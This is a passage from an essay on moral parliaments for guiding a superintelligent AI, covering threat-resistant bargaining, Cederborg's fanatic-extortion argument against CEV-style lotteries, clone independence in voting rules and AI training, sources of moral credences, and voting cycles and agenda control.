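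One way to tell a threat from a tough offer is to ask what the delegates would do if they could get no concession. In the example, the 20 would vote for B, so their talk of ruin is a threat. Saying they would vote for B unless the others proposed a better compromise would have been a tough offer.

This test fails when a theory is indifferent to a bill. Suppose a bill matters enormously to one party and not at all to another, and the second party's delegates ask for a favour in return for voting yes. This is ordinary vote trading if they would otherwise have abstained, but extortion if they would otherwise have voted no. Their theory doesn't settle which they would have done, so the designer has to, and that choice determines which deals count as extortion.

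The pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks for a mathematical version of the test in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, starting from the CoCo value, a bargaining solution that rewards threats. To calculate it, one works out what would happen if each side tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, then splits the gains from cooperating equally. If someone acquires an option that she doesn't care about but her opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent nastier options, even though nobody ever uses them.

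Diffractor blames the plausible assumption that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. She would do worse with a wheel, because her opponent could then demand that she swerve some of the time. It can make sense to give way to someone who cannot avoid doing harm, but not to someone who could choose not to do it.

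Diffractor suggests requiring each side's fallback to be its best response to the other side's fallback, assuming talks really have failed. If the 80 are going to vote for A, the 20 do best by voting for B. This rules out Ruin as a fallback, and bargaining starts from 8.8 and 3.6. Diffractor presents this as a promising direction, not a solution. Many pairs of fallbacks may pass the test, with no principled way to choose between them, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties.

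A commenter also objected that the parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to get a better fallback. Delegates cannot rewrite their theories, but whoever writes down the theories' scores could. A version of the smaller theory that valued ruin whenever others refused to compromise would pass Diffractor's test, because its delegates would actually want the ruin they threatened.

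### Cederborg's argument

The most worrying case of delegates sincerely wanting harm comes from a parliament of people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out Yudkowsky's proposal at length, uses Bostrom's model to explain how a minority could prevail. Its version gives every living person a delegate who represents her idealised wishes. Once a superintelligence could provide for people, few would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected could concentrate its influence on that issue and win.

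In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg argued that the same mechanism would reward cruelty. Suppose a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. The delegates all think that a lottery weighted by votes will decide, so the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless offered something better, and the other delegates must treat this as a real risk. If both sides prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one, nearly everyone will vote for the lesser punishment. That punishment could still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

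Later in 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's page agreeing with Cederborg and giving a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people are trolls who want to create a hell for everyone else. To the other 99%, the best future is worth 1, an empty future 0 and the trolls' hell −100. Under the random-dictator lottery, they expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty future. They would do better to let the trolls have every resource in the universe in return for harming nobody. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement the proposal.

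A superintelligence could probably devise something much worse than −100. We can measure each outcome by how much the 99% lose compared with their best future, counting an empty future as a loss of 1. If the maximum punishment is a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 100, so the majority would accept any certain loss below 100 to avoid it.

The deal must also suit the fanatics. Suppose their satisfaction rises with the square root of the loss they inflict, so a quarter of the loss gives them half the satisfaction. The lottery gives them, on average, 1% of the greatest possible satisfaction, which they could also get from a guaranteed loss of only 1. Both sides therefore prefer any guaranteed loss between 1 and 100 to the lottery, and every such deal is worse for the majority than an empty future.

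Where the deal falls in that range depends on how the delegates bargain. The Nash bargaining solution, with each side's share of the population as its exponent, gives a loss of about 1.9. If the two sides have equal exponents, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace, the loss is about 37. Both figures double if the AI can devise a punishment twice as bad. Cederborg's follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), also argues, without giving numbers, that people get more power if they want to inflict more harm.

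The argument works only if the fanatics are willing to settle. If their satisfaction were proportional to the harm, they would reject any deal with a certain loss below 100, and the majority would reject any deal with a certain loss above 100. The trolls in Yudkowsky's note must also want something besides harm, or they would have no use for the resources.

Without a deal, the fanatics lose the hidden plurality count if the 99% all vote for the same future, so any concession to them would have been unnecessary. But if the 99% split their votes equally among 100 slightly different futures, each of those futures gets 0.99% and the fanatics win with 1%.

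### How much depends on the fanatics?

Cederborg's fanatics want to torture heretics out of moral conviction, not as a strategy, and he notes that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torment is common. They might abandon it if they knew more and thought longer, but relying on that would be a large gamble. A reader of Cederborg's first post pointed out that the problem could also arise in a much milder case, where five people are dividing up cake and spankings and one of them is a sadist.

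The imbalance between good and bad outcomes matters more. In Yudkowsky's example, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an AI could create happiness as intense as the worst suffering, heaven would be 1 and hell −1 on the same scale, so the majority could lose at most 2. A 1% chance of hell instead of heaven would then lower the majority's expected value by 0.02, and the fanatics could extract very little. Humans may be able to suffer more intensely than they can be happy, but that need not be true of minds that a superintelligence designs.

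Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over preferences that concern her. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless that preference reflected concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics could then no longer vote to punish heretics, and would have nothing to bargain with.

The rule would need careful wording, because an inquisitor who thinks that pain saves souls sees himself as concerned for the heretic's well-being. It also protects only the people whose wishes the AI starts from, so fanatics who wanted to create new heretics to punish might still be able to demand something for not doing so.

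In the 2025 follow-up, Cederborg extends the argument to any AI that does what a group wants. Cederborg imagines that Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to change him. They agree on everything else, and none of them has views about individual autonomy. An AI that carries out the group's will must change Dave, even though giving each person a real say over preferences about himself would require leaving Dave alone. Cederborg concludes that such a say is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that no AI that only carries out a group's will can provide it. A designer could still use a parliament to decide everything that this protection leaves open, much as a legislature decides within the limits of a bill of rights.

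### From people to theories

Cederborg thinks his argument applies to Bostrom's parliament in principle. A moral theory that demanded the greatest possible harm to another theory would dominate it. But he considers this unlikely in practice, because it would be surprising for one person to give credence to two theories when one called for harming the other. Among billions of people, though, some are certain to want to hurt others.

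This is too reassuring, because a theory can gain the same advantage without being hostile to another theory. It only has to favour something that is terrible by the other theory's standards. Retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, makes no reference to utilitarianism, but a utilitarian counts the suffering it recommends as a loss.

A retributive theory's power depends on the punishment it requires. Most versions require punishment to be proportionate to the crime. If the worst punishment under such a theory is a loss of 2 for the other theories, on the scale used above, a 1% credence in it creates an expected loss of only 0.02. But if a theory requires eternal torment for unbelievers, and the other theories put no limit on how bad that is, any credence above zero in it makes the lottery infinitely bad for them, and their delegates would accept almost anything to avoid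 it.

The same can happen without any wish to punish. Suppose one theory holds that wild nature is valuable and should fill as many planets as possible, and another holds that preventing suffering is far more important than anything else. The first theory doesn't treat animal suffering as good, but the future it ranks highest contains wild animals suffering on an astronomical scale. Its delegates could obtain large concessions from the second theory's delegates just by intending to vote for what they think is right.

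This weakens one of the main arguments for bargaining, that it resists fanaticism. A delegate whose theory has tiny credence still cannot gain power by claiming enormous stakes for that theory, but when bargaining starts from a random dictator, the delegate can do so because other theories assign enormous stakes to what it wants.

Cederborg's remedy is hard to transfer to a parliament of theories. The AI could ignore a theory's verdict about a person unless it was based on concern for her well-being or she approved of it. But that would exclude most retributive punishment, since few criminals approve of it. Retributivism may deserve to lose, but the delegates are supposed to decide that, and this rule would decide it in advance.

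Arbital's page describes another safeguard. The people who contributed to building the AI would, after similar extrapolation, vote yes or no on the outcome for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out every part of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to ignore the welfare of others if they had unchecked power. This would remove the fanatics, but a similar rule against theories that would ignore the others would remove nearly all of them. With unchecked power, the delegates for most moral theories would simply do what their theory prescribes.

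### Changing where negotiations start

Changing the disagreement point is easier. The table shows how much the majority would lose under the Nash bargaining solution for three disagreement points. The credences (or population shares) are the exponents, and the fanatics' satisfaction again rises with the square root of the harm. The fanatics could be people or the delegates of a theory.

| Fanatics' share | Worst possible loss | Random dictator | Each side's worst outcome | Empty future |
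|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 500 | 0.0005 |

Starting the bargaining from each side's worst outcome is even more dangerous than starting from a random dictator. The majority then bargains as though the maximum punishment were certain, however few fanatics there are. Starting from an empty future solves the problem in this example, because the majority cannot lose more than 1 and the size of the worst possible punishment no longer matters.

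But an empty future is not neutral between moral theories. Delegates who regard existence as a burden would be quite content with it, so they could demand a lot, while delegates who want a flourishing future would concede a lot to avoid a breakdown in negotiations. Starting from the world as it is would raise the same difficulty, because it would favor the delegates who approve of that world most.

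Diffractor's fallback rule does not help here, because it is designed to accept the fallbacks of sincere delegates. If talks fail, the fanatics' best response is to vote for the maximum punishment, so their fallback passes the rule's test.

Dropping the lottery would take away a small group's power, but it would also give any united majority complete control again. Cederborg points out that if 51% thought it would be mildly pleasant to hurt the other 49%, the AI would hurt them. In ordinary politics such a majority would hesitate because persecution might start a civil war, but a superintelligence could carry it out at no risk to the majority.

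Replacing bargaining with a weighted sum and variance normalisation is also unsafe. Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives one option the highest possible score and every other option the lowest. With enough options, the normalisation magnifies Bob's one preference so much that he outvotes billions of people.

Cederborg says that moral theories don't face this problem, partly because a person choosing between theories considers only a few actions. A superintelligence might consider a vast number. Suppose that half the options are good and half are bad under a theory with 99% credence, and that only one of the bad options has any value under a theory with 1% credence. With *n* options, the rescaled gap between good and bad options is 2 under the first theory, and the gap between the one valued option and the rest is about √*n* under the second. The bad option is chosen once 0.01√*n* exceeds 0.99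 × 2, at about 39,000 options.

### Limiting what delegates may propose

The designer could instead keep the worst options off the agenda. The strictest version would allow only options that make every party better off than some baseline. Cederborg objects that no such options would exist with billions of people, because anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off. A single fanatic who prefers no AI to one that spares heretics could block every option the heretics would accept. A parliament of theories has fewer parties, so some options might survive, but a theory that condemns handing decisions to an AI could still block every option.

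A looser rule might exclude any option that more than a third of the delegates consider worse than an empty future. This would stop the 1% from proposing a hell for everyone else, and the 51% from proposing one for the other 49%. The rule should apply to whole plans, so that delegates can still accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another.

Groups too small to reach the blocking threshold would still be exposed. If the threshold were above 30%, for example, fanatics could propose a plan that was horrific for 30% of the delegates and tolerable for the rest, and those 30% would have to make concessions to get it withdrawn. Lowering the threshold would protect more delegates, but it would also let smaller groups block plans that nearly everyone else wanted, and demand concessions for letting them through.

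## Does the outcome depend on how moral theories are counted?

Every rule considered so far depends on how many delegates each moral theory has. The credences are meant to set those numbers, but someone must first decide what counts as a single theory. Utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total or average welfare, whether welfare means pleasure or satisfied preferences, and how much animals count, so a designer could treat utilitarianism as one theory or as dozens.

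### Ten kinds of utilitarianism

Newberry and Ord raise this problem as an objection to following one's favourite theory. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, but divides the 90% equally among ten variants. Each variant has 9%, so egoism is her favourite theory, and she must follow it even if she is 90% sure that the act it recommends is wrong. If she counts utilitarianism as a single theory, she must follow utilitarianism instead. Any favourite might turn out to be a set of slightly different theories, so the rule gives no definite answer until someone says what makes two theories distinct.

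A parliament avoids this, they argue, because its delegates vote as individuals. It doesn't matter whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten variants that "all have the same views on this choice". But if each variant favours a slightly different plan, the egoists' plan wins a plurality count by 10 votes to 9, just as it would under the favourite-theory rule. The utilitarians could unite behind one plan, but they have little reason to under the hidden plurality count, as the vote-splitting objection showed.

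Ten utilitarians might well agree on what to order for Kira's dinner, but they are much less likely to agree on exactly how to divide a galaxy among different kinds of minds. Variants also multiply quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no questions about ethics produce 1,024 complete theories. When a superintelligence chooses among options that differ in small details, a plurality vote would favour the party whose delegates agreed most closely on those details, however few they were.

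Other rules cope better. In the table, all the utilitarians rank the egoists' plan last and think the ten utilitarian plans almost equally good.

| Rule | Variants share a favourite plan | Each variant has its own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | egoist plan | egoist plan |
| Plurality, open or hidden, without deals | utilitarian plan | egoist plan |
| Approval of one's best plan only | utilitarian plan | egoist plan |
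| Proportional chances, without deals | 90% chance of the utilitarian plan | 90% chance of some utilitarian plan |
| Borda | utilitarian plan | a utilitarian plan |
| Weighted sum, each theory scored from 0 to 1 | utilitarian plan | a utilitarian plan |

Under a Borda count, the egoists' plan loses by a wide margin. With eleven plans, it gets ten points from each of ten delegates, or 100 in all, while the utilitarian delegates give the other ten plans an average of 495 points each. Approval voting would also defeat it if the utilitarians approved every plan they thought nearly best, but many forms of utilitarianism permit only the best one.

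The size of the parliament can also matter. If the same 90% credence in utilitarianism is split among 225 variants with 0.4% each, a parliament of 100 that rounds to the nearest whole delegate gives utilitarianism no seats. Newberry and Ord suggest using a larger parliament when credences involve fractions of a percent. A computer could instead give each theory a fractional vote.

### Clones at the bargaining table

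The Nash bargaining solution passes the test for identical theories if each party's credence is its exponent. Suppose a theory gains *x* from some option, and we split it into two copies with credences *a* and *b*. Together the copies contribute

*x*^*a* × *x*^*b* = *x*^(*a* + *b*)

to the product, exactly what the undivided theory would have contributed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence and count it as an advantage over following one's favourite theory.

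Splitting a theory into near-clones usually makes little difference. If two variants with 45% credence each gain 0.70 and 0.68 from an option, the product is only about 1% lower than if both gained 0.70. But if any variant gains nothing, the whole product is zero, so splitting a theory gives each new variant a veto over options that leave it no better off than disagreement. A tiny gain is enough to remove the veto if the variant's credence is small. At 1% credence, a gain of 0.0001 multiplies the product by 0.91.

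Things are worse when every party has the same bargaining weight, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace. When Jane had 70% credence in total utilitarianism and 30% in anti-natalism, the bargain sent 34% of her money to the fertility programme and the rest to malaria nets. If *f* is the programme's share, the utilitarian representative gains 7*f* − 1 over the outcome without a deal, and the anti-natalist gains 7 − 13*f*. With *n* identical utilitarian representatives, the bargain maximises

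(7*f* − 1)^*n* × (7 − 13*f*)

Splitting the utilitarian share equally between two representatives raises the programme's share to 41%, and splitting it among ten raises the figure to 50%. Together, the split theories have the same amount of money as before but more representatives in the bargaining. Whoever writes the list of theories could therefore help a favoured view by dividing it into more versions. Using credences as exponents would keep the figure at 42% for any number of representatives, but credence would then count twice, once in the shares and once in the bargaining.

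### Two ways to flick a switch

Options can have clones as well. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, a runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie flicks a switch, which would kill one person on another track, or pushes a large man in front of the train. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantian view, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two options tied for last. Her remaining 30% is in a sophisticated Kantian view, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

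To allow for ties, they use a version of the Borda rule in which an option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above. When these scores are weighted by credence, flicking the switch gets 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90. Now suppose that the switch can go left or right, with the same result. Each way of flicking it still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins, because the Kantians now rank one more option below it.

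They fix this by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's score is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above. If each of the original three has size 1/3, flicking the switch scores 16.7 and doing nothing scores 13.3. When the switch gains a second position, each position gets half the original option's size, and the scores don't change. Using sizes also keeps variance normalisation from changing when someone lists an option twice, and lets the Borda rule handle infinitely many options.

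But the sizes assigned to the options can change the decision. In Sophie's case, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man has a size above 2/7. She should therefore flick the switch if that size is one third, but let the five die if it is one quarter. The size of the pushing option determines which of the other two wins, even though nobody proposes to push him. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how to keep the result stable once the sizes are fixed, but a designer would still have to choose the sizes.

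Voting theorists have a stricter standard, called independence of clones. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, in any order. A rule is independent of clones if removing all but one of them never changes the winner, except that the remaining clone may win in place of a removed one. Plurality and Borda fail this standard. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, meets it, as do two head-to-head methods, Ranked Pairs and Schulze. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject all three because gaining support can hurt an option or a theory under these methods. A designer who wants a ranking rule for a superintelligence may therefore have to choose between protection against clones and sensible responses to changes in credence, unless she trusts the repair to the Borda rule.

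Perfect clones are also rare. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures near-clones by the share of voters who don't rank the pair next to each other, and by the average number of candidates that voters rank between them. In one example with 100 candidates, nine of ten voters rank two candidates first and second, while the tenth puts one first and the other last. Only 10% of the voters separate the pair, but the average number of candidates between them is 9.8.

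Moral theories could easily produce this pattern. For example, two plans might have identical results, but one of them requires deceiving the public. Delegates who care only about results would rank the plans next to each other, while delegates who think deception is always wrong might put them at opposite ends of their rankings. A designer who merged the plans because their results matched would remove the difference that mattered to the delegates who oppose deception.

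Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, none of the three clone-independent rules is immune to near-clones in general, however slight the difference between them. But in real votes from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating contests, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner, especially under the clone-independent rules.

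### Clones in AI training

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists vulnerability to clones among the defects that AI training inherits from voting. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the usual method of learning scores from people's comparisons has this defect. Adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the learned scores, even when the data record people's preferences perfectly.

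They then tested the effect with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original data, descriptions about romance had the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, descriptions about art scored highest, although the readers' tastes had not changed.

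Procaccia and colleagues' remedy resembles the way MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assign sizes to options. It treats all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy therefore takes weight mostly from the answer it copies and hardly affects distant answers. With these weights, adding the copies left the scores in the Paris test roughly the same. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim that near-copies are common in real training data, and the test used simulated readers and a single question.

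The weights depend on how close moral options are judged to be. For text, a program can compare numerical summaries of meaning, but it might rate a plan and a deceptive version of it as almost the same. Choosing any measure of distance between moral options requires a judgment about which differences matter.

Developers compare AI systems using tests called benchmarks, and Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on weights that stop redundant benchmarks from counting too heavily. A similar approach for moral theories would give less weight to those with many close neighbours. But a moral theory's weight is supposed to be the probability that it is true, and having close neighbours doesn't make a theory less likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say they cannot see how to use sizes to solve the problem of counting theories.

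### Where the numbers come from

Under many voting rules, splitting a theory into variants is harmless if the variants divide the theory's original credence. But a designer may list the theories first and assign credences afterwards. If she lists utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics and treats them as equally likely, utilitarianism gets 33% of the credence. If she instead lists ten forms of utilitarianism alongside the other two theories and treats all twelve entries as equally likely, utilitarianism gets 83%. No voting rule can correct this mistake, because the rule takes the credences as given. It is safer to assign credence to broad families of theories first and then divide each family's share among its variants.

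MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do not say what credences one ought to have. They also leave open whether a decision-maker should use the credences she actually has or those her evidence supports. The makers of a superintelligence therefore have little guidance on where to get the credences.

The designers could choose the credences themselves, which is simple but makes their opinions decisive. They could also survey people. *Accounting for Context*, by Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, treats a theory's credence as a stand-in for the proportion of people who want an AI to use it. Researchers often collect such opinions with stock dilemmas like Sophie's runaway train, but the answers may not show which theory people would trust in a hospital or a war.

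Who should be surveyed depends on the survey's purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that when developers train language models on people's judgements and treat those judgements as evidence about a difficult question, they should favour people with relevant expertise and may exclude everyone else. By that reasoning, the designers of a moral parliament should survey experts if its credences are meant to track moral truth, and the public if it is meant to represent the public.

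An expert survey would still not yield probabilities directly. If 30% of moral philosophers accept a theory, its probability could be much higher or lower, because philosophers may share mistakes. Fifty philosophers who all learned ethics from the same few books are also similar to clones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions.

A superintelligence could instead judge the arguments for itself. It might do this better than any committee, but if it learned ethics from human writing, it might rate a theory as more probable merely because philosophers had published many versions of it. Designers could check for this by asking for its credence in utilitarianism as a whole and, in a separate session, in each variant. If the credences in the variants added up to much more than the credence in the whole, they would depend on how the designers had listed the theories.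 Passing this test would show only that the credences were consistent.

### Parties that fit badly

The best moral theory may be one that nobody has yet formulated. A cautious designer might reserve 20 of 100 seats for unknown theories, but nobody knows how those delegates should vote. If they abstain from a proportional lottery, the other 80 delegates decide as if the reserved seats didn't exist. Nor can they count as indifferent in a Nash bargain, which picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, because a party that gains nothing from any option makes every product zero.

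The reserved delegates could instead vote for whatever keeps the most options open, so that the superintelligence could still act on a theory discovered later. This policy is sensible, but it comes from the designer rather than from the unknown theories, some of which might require urgent and irreversible action. Reserving seats also leaves open how to divide them once someone formulates one of these theories, which is part of the larger problem of revising credences over time.

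A delegate whose theory only ranks options can vote but often can't bargain. Suppose a deontologist in the case of Julia's murder trial ranks an acquittal first, a retrial second and a conviction last. The other delegates offer her a guaranteed retrial instead of a lottery weighted by votes. Accepting would rule out a conviction, but also an acquittal. If her theory gives no way to compare the gap between an acquittal and a retrial with the gap between a retrial and a conviction, the deontologist has no basis for accepting or refusing.

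MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively suggest giving such theories Borda scores, then rescaling them to have the same variance as the scores of other theories. They stress that these scores don't measure how much better one option is than another. In Julia's case, Borda scores put the retrial halfway between the other two options. The deontologist would accept the deal, because she only needs the retrial to be at least 47% of the way from her worst outcome to her best. A utilitarian who also only ranked the options would refuse, because his threshold is 53%. Whether the parliament reached a compromise would then depend on an arbitrary scoring convention.

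Theories with absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. Suppose someone has 1% credence that lying is always wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If she scores each theory's worst option across all possible decisions as 0 and its best as 1, a lie becomes as bad as that outcome, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate that this would be true even if her credence in the prohibition were one in a hundred million. Variance normalisation does better because the absolutist theory puts almost every option in one of two groups that are far apart. Its scores are therefore widely spread, and equalising variance across theories shrinks them.

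A single absolutist delegate in a parliament of 100 can't outvote the others. But if her theory forbids risking a violation for any other benefit, no finite score can represent it, so the Nash formula doesn't apply. Under a lottery, she would trade away all her other votes to make a violation slightly less likely, so she would have no influence on anything else and be easy to extort. A superintelligence's plans might also affect so many people that every plan carried some risk of breaking her rule. She would then compare plans by that risk alone.

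### When a party votes as a bloc

Merging similar theories can backfire, even though it is the obvious remedy if splitting them causes trouble. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord found this when they considered combining all theories with comparable scores into one party before dealing with the rest. We can present their example as a parliament of nine delegates.

| Theory | Delegates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
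| First (ranks only) | 4 | best | middle | worst |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The second and third theories have comparable scores, so their delegates form a party of five. The party's weighted sum favours C, then B, then A. Under the Borda rule, C now wins with 10 points to 9 for B and 8 for A. If all nine delegates had voted separately, A would have won with 12 points to 9 for B and 6 for C, because six of them represent theories that rank A first. The party casts all five votes for C, although only a narrow majority of its delegates favour C and the other two rank it last.

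If the second theory now loses all its credence, the remaining delegates favour A by four to three, so A wins only after a theory that favours it drops out. To prevent this, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would keep the comparable theories on their common scale but add each theory's scores to the final total separately. A designer can group similar theories to save computation or to find their delegates' shared interests, as long as the group doesn't vote as a bloc.

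Christian Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord that a similar reversal can occur within a single theory whose verdict depends on unknown facts. Suppose the theory gives A, B and C scores of 20, 10 and 0 in one state of the world, and 0, 10 and 20 in another, which has a 60% chance of being the actual one. On average the options score 8, 10 and 12. Rescaling stretches these small differences until they weigh as much as another theory's large ones, so the theory's delegates fight hard over an almost even choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively answer that one should score outcomes first, and then average over facts and theories together.

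### A robot with two sets of weights

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil let a theory's weight depend on how reliably an AI can apply it in the situation at hand. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It has time for only one of two burning rooms. One contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the other contains an unconscious patient.

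The robot gives 60% credence to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% to a two-level theory, under which an agent follows moral rules where they exist and calculates consequences otherwise. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under the two-level theory, so the left room is better under both.

But the robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its verdict relies on calculation. For the left room both theories must calculate, so after rescaling the credences are still 60% and 40%. For the right room, the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives and keeps its full weight. The credences there become about 13% and 87%. The weighted sums are

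- left room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- right room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories favor the left one. It would have gone left if it had applied either set of credences to both rooms. The general proof mentioned earlier assumes that the context can change the credences freely for each option.

Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants, although most of its largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. This happened mainly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most people. The comparison seems to count against Szabo and Modgil, because the rates within departments gave the better picture of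 how Berkeley treated women. The equivalent here is to look within each theory, where the left room wins.

Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot shouldn't trust a hurried forecast about the blockade, but it can allow for the forecast's unreliability without changing any credences. Suppose there is an even chance that the blockade will soon end, and that saving the insulin would then be worth nothing. The left room's scores fall to 0.5 and 2. The two-level theory now favours the right room, and with the original credences the right room wins by 1.2 to 1.1. The robot saves the patient, as Szabo and Modgil wanted, but every theory no longer opposes that choice. A parliament with fixed seats could do the same if its delegates knew how unreliable the forecast was.

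## Do the decisions stay consistent from one choice to the next?

Giving each theory a fixed number of delegates makes a single vote orderly, but it doesn't ensure that successive votes are consistent with each other. A superintelligence would make many decisions, each changing what it can do next, so small inconsistencies could add up to large losses.

### A majority for every swap

A moral parliament's preferences can be circular, which Newberry and Ord consider a major defect. Their example is a version of a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats and rank three plans as follows.

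| | Utilitarians | Kantians | Virtue ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

The utilitarians and virtue ethicists vote for plan A over plan B, the utilitarians and Kantians vote for B over C, and the Kantians and virtue ethicists vote for C over A. Whichever plan the AI adopts, two thirds of its delegates would prefer one of the others.

Suppose the AI has adopted A and decides by majority vote, taking each choice as it comes. A trading partner offers to help it switch to C for one galaxy, and two thirds of the delegates vote to accept. The partner then offers B in place of C, and A in place of B, at the same price. After three votes the AI is back with A and has lost three galaxies. If galaxies have some value under every theory, every delegate now wishes the AI had refused all three offers, but the partner can start again. The AI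 could also suffer such losses without a trading partner, by repeatedly rebuilding the same region of space and using up energy each time.

Proportional chances voting only slows the losses, because each swap has a two-thirds chance of going through. Foresight helps more if the delegates know which offers are coming and that a refusal will end them. Once they hold C, they can see that accepting B would lead to A, which two thirds of them like less than C, so they stop at C, having paid one fee. This works only if the partner stops making offers once refused.

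The weighted sum avoids cycles by giving each plan a single number. If each theory's best plan scores 1, its middle plan 0.5 and its worst 0, the three plans tie and the AI would pay nothing to switch. But this only works if the scale stays the same from one decision to the next. If the AI applies variance normalisation separately to each pair of plans, the gap between the two plans becomes the same size for every theory. The weighted sum then gives the same result as a majority vote, and the cycle returns.

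### Who sets the agenda

When preferences run in a circle, the order of voting decides the result, because the plan that enters last always wins. If the parliament votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes over options that vary along two or more dimensions, such as how much of the universe to devote to pleasure and how much to wilderness. Unless some option can beat or tie with every other, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other, so whoever writes the agenda can get whatever she wants. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting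 Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and noted that the chain can end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

For example, suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates, who are dividing 90 galaxies among the theories. Each delegate cares only about how many galaxies her own theory gets, and any left over go unused.

| | Utilitarians | Kantians | Virtue ethicists | Who votes for the change |
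|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| After one vote | 35 | 35 | 0 | utilitarians, Kantians |
| After two votes | 40 | 0 | 5 | utilitarians, virtue ethicists |
| After three votes | 0 | 5 | 10 | Kantians, virtue ethicists |

Every change passes by two to one, yet no theory ends up with more than a third of what it had at the start.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, spell out what McKelvey's picture of an all-powerful agenda setter assumes:

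- She knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters notice even tiny differences between options and vote accordingly.
- They vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, without looking ahead.
- She can have the existing policy voted on first, whereas parliaments usually put it last.
- She can make as many proposals as she likes, however much they differ.

Feld and colleagues also show that it is hard to move the outcome away from the centre of opinion. They plot each voter's ideal policy as a point on a plane and assume voters prefer options closer to their ideal. A median line is one with no more than half the voters on either side, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius *r* and the existing policy is at distance *d* from its centre, *k* votes cannot move the outcome further than *d* + 2*kr* from that centre. When the yolk is small,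 an agenda setter who wants an extreme result needs a long series of proposals that swing widely from one side to the other. She never needs more than two votes to move the outcome closer to the centre.

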